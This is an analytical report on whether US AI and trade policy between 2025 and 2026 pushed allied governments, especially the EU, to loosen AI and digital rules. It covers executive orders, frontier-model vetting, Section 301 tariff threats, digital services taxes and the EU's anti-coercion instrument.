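# How changes in US policy affect AI regulation in allied countries

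## What changed in Washington, and how to tell influence from coincidence

Most companies that build the most capable AI systems are American, but the United States has no general federal law on AI. Federal policy comes mainly through executive orders, which are a president's instructions to government agencies, and a new president can cancel them on the first day in office. Allied governments have worked more slowly and mostly through legislatures. The European Union adopted a comprehensive law, the AI Act, in 2024, while Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia have variously passed, drafted, postponed or abandoned their own rules.

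Between January 2025 and the end of 2026, Washington changed its AI policy twice, first towards deregulation and then towards vetting the most advanced models before release. Over the same months, several allies loosened or delayed their own rules. They may have done so under American pressure, to copy a policy they admired, or to keep investors from leaving for the United States. Or the US may have had no influence, and governments on both sides may have separately reached the same conclusion because they feared falling behind in AI. The cause matters because an ally may restore a rule it dropped under threat once the threat goes away, but probably won't restore one that its own industry wanted gone.

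### Two changes of direction

President Joe Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023. Its regulation was modest. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), counts only two main kinds of rule in it for AI and cloud companies. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to a White House letter, *House Document 119-28* (2025). The exact date matters because arguments about influence depend on the order of events. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) mistakenly gives the date as 23 January, when Trump signed a second order.

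In that second order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump made "global AI dominance" the aim of US policy and told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any actions that stood in the way, and grant every available exemption until they had done so. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days.

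The plan appeared in July 2025, with diplomacy as one of its three parts. On 23 July Trump also signed an order to promote exports of complete American AI packages to allies and partners. The packages include hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications for fields such as health care and farming, according to an editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster. By then Washington was also complaining about allies' rules, as Vice-President JD Vance had done at a summit in Paris in February.

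*Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky et al., 2025) describes an order of 11 December that directs the Justice and Commerce departments and other agencies to act against state AI laws. Some Republican legislators had already tried and failed to get a moratorium on such laws through Congress. The administration's action against its own states implies that it objected to AI regulation itself, as well as to foreign rules on American companies. Its complaint about European platform rules and digital taxes was that they discriminate against American firms. An ally could therefore resolve one of these objections without resolving the other.

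The turn towards vetting began in April 2026, when Anthropic, an American frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models of its time), announced that its model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, then suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that technology companies and other parts of the White House pushed back. Trump then postponed signing a draft order on voluntary reporting. According to *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*, from Axios, he said he did not want to threaten America's lead over China.

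Less than two weeks later, on 2 June 2026, he signed a slimmer version, order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its section on frontier models works in steps:

- Security agencies build a classified set of tests for the cyber abilities of AI models, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as a "covered frontier model".
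- Agencies design a voluntary framework with developers, who can ask whether a model under development is covered.
- If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and the two sides choose those partners together.
- A closing clause rules out reading any of this as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

News reports tended to simplify the third step. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (PBS, 2026) described up to a month of vetting before public release, but the 30 days end at the release to partners, which may come well before the public release. The order concerns cyber capability and contains nothing about hiring software, online content, or what foreign governments should do.

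Officials soon went further than the order's text. On 12 June the Commerce Department put Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models under export controls, and two weeks later OpenAI, at the government's request, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. His think tank is a persistent critic of the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached the same view. CSIS had judged the order light-touch based on its text. These assessments can both be correct, since CSIS was judging the document and the others were judging how officials used it.

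It is somewhat unclear what example the US is setting for allies that want to follow it. Agencies finished the voluntary framework in August, but in September *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had not released it. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

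The reversal helps separate US influence from other causes. Allies that follow Washington should have loosened their AI rules in 2025 and tightened them after June 2026, at least for frontier models. Allies that loosened because their own businesses complained of paperwork had no reason to reverse course when Trump did. The test is imperfect because news of Mythos reached every government at the same time, but it is more informative than if US policy had moved in only one direction.

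### Which allied rules are exposed

Six allied policies are the likeliest targets, and only three of them are about AI in the strict sense.

- The AI Act's high-risk rules impose duties such as documentation and monitoring on AI used in fields like hiring, credit, education and policing, and an amending law of 2026, the AI Omnibus, has postponed them.
- The AI Act's general-purpose model rules oblige developers of broadly capable models to document them, with extra safety duties for the most powerful.
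- The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's law on how online platforms handle content, including illegal content.
- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) restricts how the largest platforms may use their market power.
- Digital services taxes take a share of large technology companies' revenue from users in a given country.
- Britain's voluntary testing consists of examinations of frontier models by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that relies on the developers' agreement.

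The DSA, the DMA and the digital taxes fall mostly on large American companies, which therefore have a motive to ask their government for help. Kevin Allison and Venesa Rugova, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington, note that the Trump administration has long treated all three as protectionism. Most of the labs covered by the general-purpose model rules are also American, so they have a similar motive. But the high-risk rules apply to any European bank that scores borrowers by algorithm and any employer that uses one to screen job applications. They face plenty of European opposition, which makes it harder to attribute a retreat on them to US pressure.

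Britain's AI testing depends on American labs sharing their models and the US government allowing it, so it could stop without any tariff or public threat.

### How policies travel between countries

Political scientists call it diffusion when one government's choices depend systematically on earlier choices elsewhere. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, set out four mechanisms of diffusion to explain why so many countries adopted free markets and democracy in the late twentieth century. Their null hypothesis is that each government acted independently, for domestic reasons. They also warn that shocks affecting many countries at once, such as a change in world prices, can produce matching policies without any influence between governments.

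When most people talk about American pressure, they mean coercion, in which a powerful country changes a weaker one's incentives so that it adopts a policy it would otherwise have refused. To demonstrate coercion, Simmons and colleagues require an account of who did the coercing, evidence that they wanted this policy, and the channel through which they got it. They also allow for a softer form, in which a large country changes its own policy and leaves others little choice but to adapt. American vetting of AI models may work this way. If a lab holds back a model everywhere while US agencies examine it, users in Berlin or Ottawa have to wait too, even though their governments have decided nothing.

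Under competition, a government cuts rules without being asked, because a rival has cut them and it fears losing investment or exports. A country's economic equals matter more here than the great powers, although the United States can be both. Simmons and colleagues report a study by Duane Swank, which found that countries with economies organised like America's followed its 1986 corporate tax reform most closely, mainly because they were competing for investment. By analogy, Britain and Canada would feel competitive pressure from American deregulation of AI sooner than Germany would.

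Learning means that a government changes its beliefs because of evidence from abroad, so a policy should spread faster when it has visibly worked. Learning seems a poor explanation for allied deregulation in 2025, since American deregulation was only months old and had hardly had time to show results. Governments also learn selectively. In another study from the same collection, Chang Kil Lee and David Strang found that rich countries acted on evidence that shrinking the public sector helped growth and heavily discounted evidence that it did not.

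With imitation, which Simmons and colleagues call emulation, a government adopts a policy because leaders, peers or experts consider it proper, whether or not anyone has shown that it works. AI safety institutes, which Britain started in 2023 and Canada had copied by November 2024, plausibly spread by some mixture of imitation and learning. *Transnational diffusion*, a later review, still sorts the literature by the four mechanisms, but the boundaries between them are not always clear. Simmons and colleagues concede that with a dominant country it can be hard to tell coercion from imitation.

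### Weaponized interdependence

The usual instrument of coercion is closing a large market, but for AI the instrument may be different. Farrell and Newman (2019) observe in *Weaponised interdependence* that a few hubs come to carry most of the traffic in global finance and information networks. New participants join the nodes that already have the most connections, because that is where the other users are. Many of those hubs are in the United States. A state with legal authority over a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

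"Weaponized Interdependence" distinguishes control of a chokepoint from market size, where a country uses access to its consumers as leverage, and from dependence between two countries, where one relies on the other for some good. A country that controls a chokepoint can put pressure on third parties. When Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, his government threatened penalties against European firms that kept trading with Iran, some of them with no presence in the United States, and European governments could do little to protect them.

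Farrell and Newman argue that a state that controls a hub also needs domestic institutions that can order its use. In 2019 they judged that Washington, acting with its allies, could both monitor international bank messaging and cut countries off from it, but could only monitor the internet because it had no legal means of requiring companies to cut another country off. For frontier AI models, the export controls of June 2026 seem to supply the missing institution. They showed that a department of the US government can cut customers off from a commercial model within days.

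Under the theory, goods with many interchangeable suppliers do not produce chokepoints, so every capable model that someone else publishes weakens this one. In *The Weaponized World Economy* (2025), Farrell and Newman add that targets respond by disconnecting, hiding or retaliating. China retaliated in 2025 by using its hold on rare-earth minerals, and won back access to some American chip technology. They find Europe much less able to use its own strengths, because its institutions are too weak to act quickly.

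### The Brussels effect and the argument that it is fading

Influence also runs the other way. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's habit of setting rules for the rest of the world without negotiating them. A company that wants European customers must meet European rules, and it will apply them everywhere if that costs less than running two versions of a product. It then has less reason to fight similar laws at home, so they become easier to pass. The incentive to apply European rules worldwide is weaker for AI, because a lab that dislikes them can launch later in Europe or leave out some features there, which is cheaper than building a separate model.

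Allison and Rugova think the effect is giving way to a "Washington Pull". Their evidence dates from late 2025, when the European Commission proposed to delay parts of the AI Act and relax some data rules, and the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, replied that this was not enough. But their account also gives Europe reasons to retreat that have little to do with Lutnick. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had warned about European competitiveness a year earlier. Politicians had found it easier to add digital rules than to join up capital markets or build a single market for digital services. The €20 billion that the EU planned to put into AI factories over five years was less than a tenth of what the three largest American cloud companies planned to spend in 2025.

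Other facts in the same account are evidence against a collapse. The Commission left the DSA and the DMA out of its proposal, and it opened three DMA investigations into cloud services the day before publishing the proposal. The EU also has an anti-coercion instrument, a law that allows countermeasures against countries that use trade to pressure it. The safest reading is that European rules have lost some influence abroad, but it remains unclear how much of that loss Washington caused.

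### When an ally gives way

Coercion lends itself to a little arithmetic. Suppose Washington threatens an ally with some cost unless it drops a rule. Let p be the probability, as the ally's government judges it, that Washington will carry out the threat, and C the cost to the ally if it does. Let V be the value the government sets on the rule, and D the domestic price of being seen to yield, in votes, coalition partners or reputation. The government yields when

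p × C > V + D

If, to use invented figures, a tariff would cost €20 billion, the rule is worth €3 billion to the government, and giving way would do political damage equivalent to €2 billion, then the government should give way when the tariff is more than 25 per cent likely. Real quantities are less exact, and a government may misjudge any of them, but the inequality still helps to clarify the decision.

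Issue linkage means making a concession in one field depend on a concession in another. It is attractive because Washington can pick whichever cost is largest, even if that cost is unrelated to the rule it dislikes. Lutnick did this when he tied relief from steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in the DSA and DMA.

D can also be negative. Simmons and colleagues cite work on governments that accept loans from the International Monetary Fund because the attached conditions let them blame an outsider for reforms they already favoured. An ally looking for a similar excuse will yield to a weak threat.

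The simple version assumes that the US won't penalize an ally that yields. If the ally expects a probability q of being penalized anyway, yielding only reduces the risk from p to q, and the condition becomes (p − q) × C > V + D. If Washington answers each concession with a further demand, it raises q and weakens the case for conceding. This risk also makes delay attractive, because a government that postpones a rule gives up only part of V and can resume it later if the concession doesn't help.

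The inequality can hold without a spoken threat. A government can estimate p for itself and drop a plan before Washington notices it. Such restraint is probably common, but it is hard to document because it leaves no record of a demand or a refusal.

### Four checks on any particular case

A specific US request followed by a matching concession is much stronger evidence of influence than a general American dislike of regulation. Pressure on one rule does not by itself explain a retreat on another. If American officials demanded changes to the DSA and the ally postponed its high-risk AI rules, then either the ally was offering an easier concession or the delay had another cause.

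Timing helps distinguish influence from coincidence, but it can mislead. A process that was under way before 20 January 2025 did not begin with Trump's orders, although US pressure may have changed how it ended. Axios's article on the Anthropic controls also reported an EU initiative to reduce dependence on foreign technology. The Commission had launched that initiative earlier in the month, before the controls, but reading about the two together could make it look like a response. An early date does not fully rule out US influence, because a government may hold back in anticipation of US demands.

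Ministers, negotiators and leaked documents can show which argument persuaded a government, but the people who speak or leak have their own interests. A government that gave in to a US threat will usually prefer to say it was simplifying its rules, while one that wanted the change anyway may be glad to let the US take the blame. Insider accounts are therefore most credible when they embarrass the person giving them.

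The United States and its allies may also be responding to the same causes, such as fear of falling behind in AI, lobbying by companies that operate in every capital, or a sudden jump in what models can do. An ally that tightens its rules on frontier models after June 2026 may be following Trump's order or reacting to news of Mythos. The most useful test is to compare allies. If American pressure caused the changes, the allies most dependent on the United States for trade, technology or defence should have moved first and furthest. If they all moved alike, a common cause is more likely. In some cases a credible threat and a strong domestic motive will both have been present, each sufficient on its own, and then there is no correct way to say how much each contributed.

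## Tariff threats and trade investigations

Trump makes his tariff threats in public, so they are the easiest kind of American pressure to document. Each one threatens to make European steel, cars or wine more expensive in America unless a European government changes a largely unrelated rule on app stores, online content or the taxation of advertising. Hardly any of these demands name the AI Act. Washington has targeted the DSA, the DMA and digital services taxes, and AI rules come up mostly as a concession a government could offer instead.

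### The legal powers behind a threat

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs, so a president can impose them only under powers Congress has delegated. For most of 2025 Trump relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, because it required no investigation and, as he read it, set no limit. The Supreme Court struck those tariffs down in February 2026. Trump replaced them with a 10 per cent tariff on most imports under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which can last at most 150 days. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Starts Trade Probe Into China, EU as Trump Revives Duties*, he complained that his remaining powers were less flexible than the emergency law.

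Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows tariffs on goods whose import threatens national security, after an investigation by the Commerce Department. It is the legal basis for the tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars, which the Supreme Court's ruling left in place. The department can also add products to the list. In August 2025 it added 407 categories of goods containing steel or aluminium, according to the European Parliament's *Agreement reached to put EU-US trade on a more stable footing*. A president can lower these tariffs more or less when he likes, so he can offer relief in return for concessions that have no legal bearing on whether the imports threaten national security, such as a promise to go easier on Apple.

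Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 is the power suited to complaints about foreign regulations. It covers practices that are "unjustifiable", "unreasonable" or "discriminatory" and that burden American commerce. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates trade agreements and is headed by Jamieson Greer, runs the investigations. The penalties can go beyond tariffs on goods. In December 2025 USTR warned that "U.S. law permits the assessment of fees or restrictions on foreign services" (MacRumors, *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement*, 2025). USTR listed European companies that could suffer, including Mistral, the French developer of AI models.

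The ruling made Trump's tariff threats harder to carry out. Until February 2026, he could announce a broad tariff in a social media post and start collecting it within days or weeks. Since then he has needed either a national security finding for the product concerned or a completed Section 301 case.

### How a Section 301 case runs

A case on a foreign regulation goes through these stages:

1. A company petitions the USTR, or the agency opens a case on its own initiative. It publishes a notice and must ask the foreign government for consultations.
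2. The public sends written comments and the agency holds a hearing.
3. Within 12 months of opening the case, the agency decides whether the practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and whether it burdens American commerce.
4. If it finds against the foreign government, it normally proposes a penalty, such as a tariff on a list of goods, and takes comments on that too.
5. The penalty is due within 30 days of the decision, but the agency can put it off for up to 180 days if talks are going well. It lapses after four years unless an American company that benefits from it asks for more.

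The case against France's digital services tax illustrates the pace of these investigations. The USTR's *Initiation of a Section 301 Investigation of France's Digital Services Tax* records that the agency opened the case in July 2019, held a hearing in August, issued a report against France on 2 December and held two days of hearings on the proposed tariffs in January 2020. The agency later settled on a 25 per cent tariff on $1.3 billion of French goods, including cosmetics and handbags, but suspended it before anyone had paid.

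Cases move at a similar speed now, even when the government wants to finish quickly. On 11 March 2026 the USTR (2026) opened investigations into excess manufacturing capacity in the EU, China and other economies. Greer wanted to finish before the 150-day tariff expired in July, but the agency did not propose penalties until 25 November. Parallel cases over countries' failure to keep out goods made with forced labour did finish in time. Based on these cases, a DMA case opened in December 2026 would probably not produce a tariff before late spring 2027.

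A slow trade investigation can still help the government threatening tariffs. In *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that usually sides with the technology industry, recommends trying diplomacy first and, if that fails, opening a Section 301 investigation of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA). It argues that the investigation would itself create leverage, gather evidence and end in a formal finding. ITIF also worries that other countries are copying the DMA, and its proposal is meant partly to discourage them.

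The Commission argues that the DMA does not discriminate against American companies, because it applies to any company above certain thresholds for size and number of users. ITIF disagrees because six of the seven companies the Commission has placed under it have American parents. The seventh is ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

### From Turnberry to the steel offer

On 21 February 2025, Trump told the US Trade Representative to consider reopening the cases on digital services taxes that President Biden's government had closed in 2021. He later threatened the EU with broader tariffs of 30 per cent from 1 August. On 27 July, he and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, agreed a deal in Turnberry, Scotland. The United States would charge no more than 15 per cent on most EU goods, and the EU would drop its tariffs on American industrial goods. European officials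 have since said that security was a large part of why they accepted.

The EU left Turnberry believing that it had kept its digital laws out of the trade deal. The EU and the US published their joint statement on 21 August. Four days later Trump posted that countries with digital taxes, digital services legislation or digital markets rules would face substantial extra tariffs and limits on exports of American chips unless they removed these measures. He didn't name any countries or set a date.

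In early September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under ordinary competition law, and Trump threatened to open a Section 301 case in response (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). On 24 November, Lutnick told European trade ministers in Brussels that tariffs on steel and aluminium could come down if the EU changed its approach to digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called the offer blackmail. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU steel exports to US plummet 30 percent after Trump tariffs* described it as unacceptable to Brussels.

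The EU took almost a year to carry out the Turnberry deal because Trump's threats to take over Greenland and the Supreme Court's ruling both interrupted the work. Trump then set a deadline of 4 July 2026, the 250th anniversary of American independence, and threatened a 25 per cent tariff on cars if the EU missed it, which led the European Parliament to hold an emergency vote. Parliament approved the deal in June by 440 votes to 151, and the member states gave their final approval on 25 June, according to *EU-US trade deal to take effect before Trump deadline* (The Straits Times, 2026). *EU fast-tracks US tariff deal, adds three Trump safeguards* (Huang, 2026) describes the protections the EU added: the Commission can withdraw the tariff cuts if Washington breaks its promises, the arrangement ends in 2029 unless the EU renews it, and the Commission can suspend the cuts if American tariffs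 on steel and aluminium products remain above 15 per cent after 31 December 2026.

Trump returned to the issue of digital taxes within days of the Parliament's vote. In mid-June he threatened a 100 per cent tariff on French wine and champagne unless France dropped its tax. The same month, he extended the threat to imports from any EU country planning a new digital tax, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. Given the Supreme Court's ruling, it is unclear what law would have let him impose these tariffs quickly.

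The largest dispute came in July. On the 21st, Foo (2026) reported that 25 members of Congress had written to Trump asking for trade investigations of Europe's digital laws. Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for favouring its own services in search results and for stopping app developers from pointing users to cheaper offers outside its store. Google had 60 days to comply or face further fines (Feng, 2026). Greer complained that the EU's fines on Google came to more than 2 per cent of the EU budget, which is more than many member states contribute. The next day Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices and predicted that the fines "will be entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026). A Google spokesperson thanked the administration for its engagement.

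By October, Washington had gone back to the steel offer. Penfrat (2026), a digital rights campaigner in Brussels, quoted a Politico report that the United States had again warned that it would not cut tariffs on steel and a range of other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA. According to two unnamed people, the Commission had told national governments about the warning at a meeting the week before. The Commission declined to comment. This secondhand account is weaker evidence than a public statement, but the warning repeats what Lutnick had said openly eleven months earlier.

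In early December 2026, the US and the EU face overlapping trade deadlines. On 25 November the USTR proposed tariffs on 14 trading partners over excess capacity, and Reuters' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026) reported that the EU's rate would stay within the 15 per cent cap. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) gives 5 January 2027 as the last day for comments, and a hearing follows on 25 January. American duties on some steel and aluminium goods remain at 50 per cent, and from 1 January the EU may suspend its own tariff cuts in response. On 1 December, Euronews asked in *EU-US trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs hit 50%* (2026) whether the EU would retaliate.

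### Whether a case on the DSA or the DMA exists

Trump declared in a post on 24 July that the post itself should serve as notice of a trade investigation, but the USTR does not appear to have opened one. Under the statute, an investigation starts when the agency publishes a notice and asks for consultations, and no such notice on the DSA or the DMA seems to have become public by early December.

Other evidence also suggests that the USTR has not opened an investigation of the DMA. The USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* listed no cases on either law as of January 2026. Greer said in February that discrimination against American technology companies could be a subject for later cases. ITIF was still writing about a future investigation of the DMA in June, and the members of Congress were still asking for one in July. The USTR can open a case promptly when it chooses to. In the summer of 2026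 it opened one on what Germany pays for innovative medicines, requested consultations, and set a comment deadline of 10 August and a hearing for 22 September. This evidence does not prove that no notice on the DMA exists, so the question is best treated as unsettled.

The EU faces Section 301 tariffs over forced labour and proposed ones over excess capacity. Neither set concerns digital rules, though some headlines blur this distinction. In April, The Korea Times (2026) reported that Greer wanted "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea, Australia and the EU while his office was conducting Section 301 investigations into all three. Each government could reasonably suspect that its digital rules would affect the results of those investigations.

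### What a tariff would cost the EU

Under the earlier inequality, a government yields to a threat when the threat's expected cost, p × C, exceeds the value of the rule, V, plus the domestic harm from yielding, D.

Take a threat to raise the tariff on all EU goods from 15 to 25 per cent. The European Commission's *The EU-US trade deal* puts EU goods exports to the United States in 2025 at €555 billion. The rest are assumptions:

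- Exporters keep their own prices unchanged, so American buyers pay 10/115, or 8.7 per cent, more.
- For each 1 per cent rise in price, Americans buy 2 per cent less. Exports then fall by 17.4 per cent, or about €97 billion a year.
- Europe loses 20 cents of income for each euro of lost sales, because companies find some other customers and save on materials and imported parts.

These figures give C = €97 billion × 0.2, or roughly €19 billion a year. If the Commission thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington will carry out the threat, the expected cost is about €5.8 billion a year. The Commission should yield if the value it places on enforcing the DMA, plus the political damage from yielding, is less than that.

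The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If buyers respond half as strongly and Europe loses only 10 cents per euro, C falls to about €5 billion. If buyers respond twice as strongly and Europe loses 30 cents, C rises to €58 billion. V is even harder to estimate, because the DMA's intended benefits are cheaper apps and new competitors rather than fines.

The chance that the EU would be penalized even after yielding matters just as much. Suppose the Commission thinks that after softening the DMA it would still face a 20 per cent chance of the same tariff over some other complaint. Yielding would then reduce the risk by only 10 points and be worth €1.9 billion a year instead of €5.8 billion. The Commission has grounds to think this way. On 14 August, three weeks after the quarrel over Google, the United States was pressing the EU to ease its laws on companies' global supply chains, according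 to CNA's *US raises pressure on EU to 'deliver' on non-tariff trade commitments* (2026).

The steel offer is worth much less. According to EUROMETAL's *EU-US trade agreement needs to be balanced*, EU exports of iron and steel to the United States fell 30 per cent, to 1.05 million tonnes, between July and November 2025. That is a loss of 0.45 million tonnes, or about 1.1 million a year. At an assumed €900 a tonne, Europe loses about €1 billion in sales and, on the same 20 per cent assumption, €0.2 billion in income. This estimate leaves out aluminium and other products that contain metal, which could multiply the figure several times. Even if the loss were ten times larger, it would be about a tenth of the cost of the general tariff. Lutnick's offer has lasted because the steel tariffs survived the Supreme Court, but on these numbers it is worth too little to justify trading away the DMA.

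### Who gave way over digital taxes

Digital services taxes offer the best comparison among allies because Washington made nearly the same demand of many governments. The United States began investigating France's tax in 2019 and opened investigations into ten more targets in June 2020, including Britain, India, Italy, Spain, Austria and the EU (Crowell, *USTR Launches 301 Investigations into Digital Services Taxes*, 2020).

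| Government | Tax | American threat | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 3%, first payments due 30 June 2025 | Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June 2025 and promised a new tariff within a week | Announced repeal on 29 June |
| India | 2% on foreign online sellers, 6% on online advertising | Section 301 case from 2020; new general tariffs due in April 2025 | Ended the 2% levy in August 2024 and the 6% levy in April 2025 |
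| Britain | 2% since 2020 | Section 301 case from 2020; renewed threat in February 2025 | Kept the tax in its May 2025 trade deal |
| France | 3% since 2019 | Section 301 case from 2019; 100% tariff on wine threatened in June 2026 | Still collecting the tax in July 2026 |
| Austria, Italy, Spain | 3% to 5% | Section 301 cases from 2020; renewed threat in February 2025 | Kept the taxes under a 2021 settlement |

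Canada is the clearest case of coercion. Trump broke off trade talks and threatened new tariffs over Canada's digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, hours before companies were due to pay. Canada sends roughly three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so the threatened economic cost was far larger than the few billion dollars the tax would have raised. Conceding was also politically easy, since much of Canadian business disliked the tax and Prime Minister Mark Carney had inherited it from his predecessor. Talks resumed after the concession, but Trump broke them off again in October 2025 over a television advertisement by the province of Ontario.

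India's reasons for dropping its two levies are less clear. It dropped the first while Biden was president, eight months before Trump's general tariffs. Complaints from Indian business and a plan to simplify taxes may have mattered more than US pressure in that decision. It dropped the second in the week those tariffs were due, which suggests a gesture ahead of trade talks.

European digital services taxes survived one round of US tariff threats through a compromise. Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025) explains that more than 135 countries agreed in October 2021 on a global tax reform under which countries would withdraw these taxes. In the meantime, Austria, France, Italy, Spain and Britain promised companies some credit against future tax bills, and the United States closed its cases without collecting the threatened tariffs. The reform then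 stalled, so the five countries kept their taxes, and the US promise not to retaliate held until Trump returned to office.

Canada, the ally most dependent on the American market, gave way fastest, which fits the idea that such dependence matters. Unlike Canada, EU members also belong to a customs union in which goods move freely, so a tariff on one member's exports is harder to enforce. Trump's choice of French wine as a target makes sense for that reason, because French wine is difficult to pass off as another member's product.

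The EU as a whole may have dropped a digital levy in anticipation of US pressure, without Trump threatening that particular levy. The Commission had considered charging digital companies to help fund the EU's next long-term budget, but left the levy out of the proposal it published in mid-July 2025, less than two weeks before the Turnberry deal. But governments disagreed about the levy anyway, and the Commission has never given American pressure as its reason.

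### How often Section 301 has worked

The standard study, *Reciprocity and Retaliation in U.S. Trade Policy* (1994), by Thomas Bayard and Kimberly Ann Elliott, examines 72 cases that the United States began after 1975 and concluded by 1994. American negotiators at least partly achieved their aims in about half of them. They were more likely to do so when the target depended heavily on the American market, and when the complaint was about a plain barrier at the border, such as a quota, rather than a domestic regulation.

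In a later study of American threats between 1975 and 2000, Krzysztof Pelc found that governments were also less willing to concede to threats they considered illegitimate. Both findings weaken Washington's position on the DMA, a domestic law that the European Parliament passed by a large majority. Europeans widely see the demand to suspend it as an attack on their right to legislate.

The success rate of one half relies on a generous definition of success, "at least partly achieved". By that definition, the 2021 settlement over digital taxes would be a success for the United States, because five European governments agreed in principle to withdraw their taxes, although all of them went on collecting the money. If success meant that the tax was gone a few years later, India would be the only success among the countries listed here with a case from 2019 or 2020, and even that is doubtful.

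Formal Section 301 cases are also a selective sample. Governments that give in to a threat, as Canada did, never face a formal case, so a count of cases omits the quickest American victories. It omits failed threats too, such as Trump's August 2025 post, which produced no visible concession from the EU, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

### The anti-coercion instrument

The EU's anti-coercion instrument, Regulation (EU) 2023/2675, has been in force since December 2023. It defines economic coercion as a foreign government's use or threat of trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act. Lutnick's offer fits that definition closely, and so does a 100 per cent tariff on wine meant to make France repeal a tax.

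The procedure is about as slow as the American one. The Commission has up to four months to examine a case. The member states then decide, normally within eight to ten weeks, whether coercion has taken place, which requires a qualified majority of 55 per cent of the states with 65 per cent of the population. The Commission must try to negotiate before it acts. It can then impose tariffs, and it can also restrict American companies' access to public contracts, their trade in services, their investments or the protection of their intellectual property. The last three would hurt the United States more than tariffs on goods, because it sells the EU far more services than it buys, a surplus the Commission puts at €178 billion.

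The EU does not appear to have used the instrument against anyone by early December 2026. It came closest in January, when Trump threatened several European countries with tariffs over Greenland and French President Emmanuel Macron called on the EU to use it. Trump withdrew the threat within days.

Several reasons may explain the restraint. Germany's car makers and Ireland's drug plants have more to lose from a trade war than most, and a few large states can block a majority. Using the instrument would also put the 15 per cent ceiling at risk, and Europe relies on American help with its defence. The Turnberry safeguards give the Commission a milder way to respond, since it can suspend the EU's tariff cuts without first declaring an ally a coercer. Supporters of the instrument can argue that its existence deters Washington from going further. That may be true, but it is hard to confirm because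 threats that Washington never made leave no evidence.

### Whether the rules changed

American pressure does not appear to have removed any obligation from the DSA or the DMA, and the Commission has continued to fine American companies since Trump took office. In 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA, and X €120 million under the DSA. In July 2026 it fined Google €890 million, bringing the total to €1.71 billion.

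American influence on the timing and size of the fines is harder to rule out. The Commission opened its DMA investigations of Apple, Meta and Google together in March 2024. It finished with Apple and Meta in 13 months, close to the law's target of 12. The Google case took 28 months, and the Commission announced the fine four weeks after the EU gave its final approval to the Turnberry deal. In September 2025, press reports said that Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, had held up an earlier Google fine because he feared American tariffs, though the Commission issued it a few days later. The July fine was about $1 billion, far below the DMA's maximum of 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue, which is about $40 billion for Google's parent company. But regulators often start with low fines under a new law, and complicated cases often run late, so neither the delay nor the size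 of the fine is proof of American influence.

The EU has also agreed to talk. Greer said in April 2026 that his government was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever", and the two sides have set up a Digital Dialogue. The Commission presents the dialogue as ordinary cooperation, but Washington can use it to ask for lighter enforcement. The Commission could grant that case by case without amending any law, and outsiders would struggle to detect it.

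The EU loosened one major digital law in 2026, when the AI Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules. Neither Lutnick's November 2025 offer nor the October 2026 message included a request for this delay.

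## Trade-deal clauses that limit AI rules

A clause in a trade agreement stays in force until one side ends the agreement, whereas an ally facing a tariff threat can wait to see whether Trump loses interest. The clause also covers laws that nobody has drafted yet, so the ally's officials have to check each new bill against it and may drop some ideas before they reach a minister. In the earlier inequality, a clause raises p, the chance of a penalty, because Washington can present a tariff as a response to a broken promise.

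The EU has already trimmed an AI rule because of such clauses, although they were in its trade agreements with countries other than the United States. *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* (Jones, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports that the EU scaled back its plans while drafting the AI Act to stay consistent with its trade commitments on source code. The final law lets authorities see the source code of a high-risk system only on a reasoned request and after other checks have proved insufficient.

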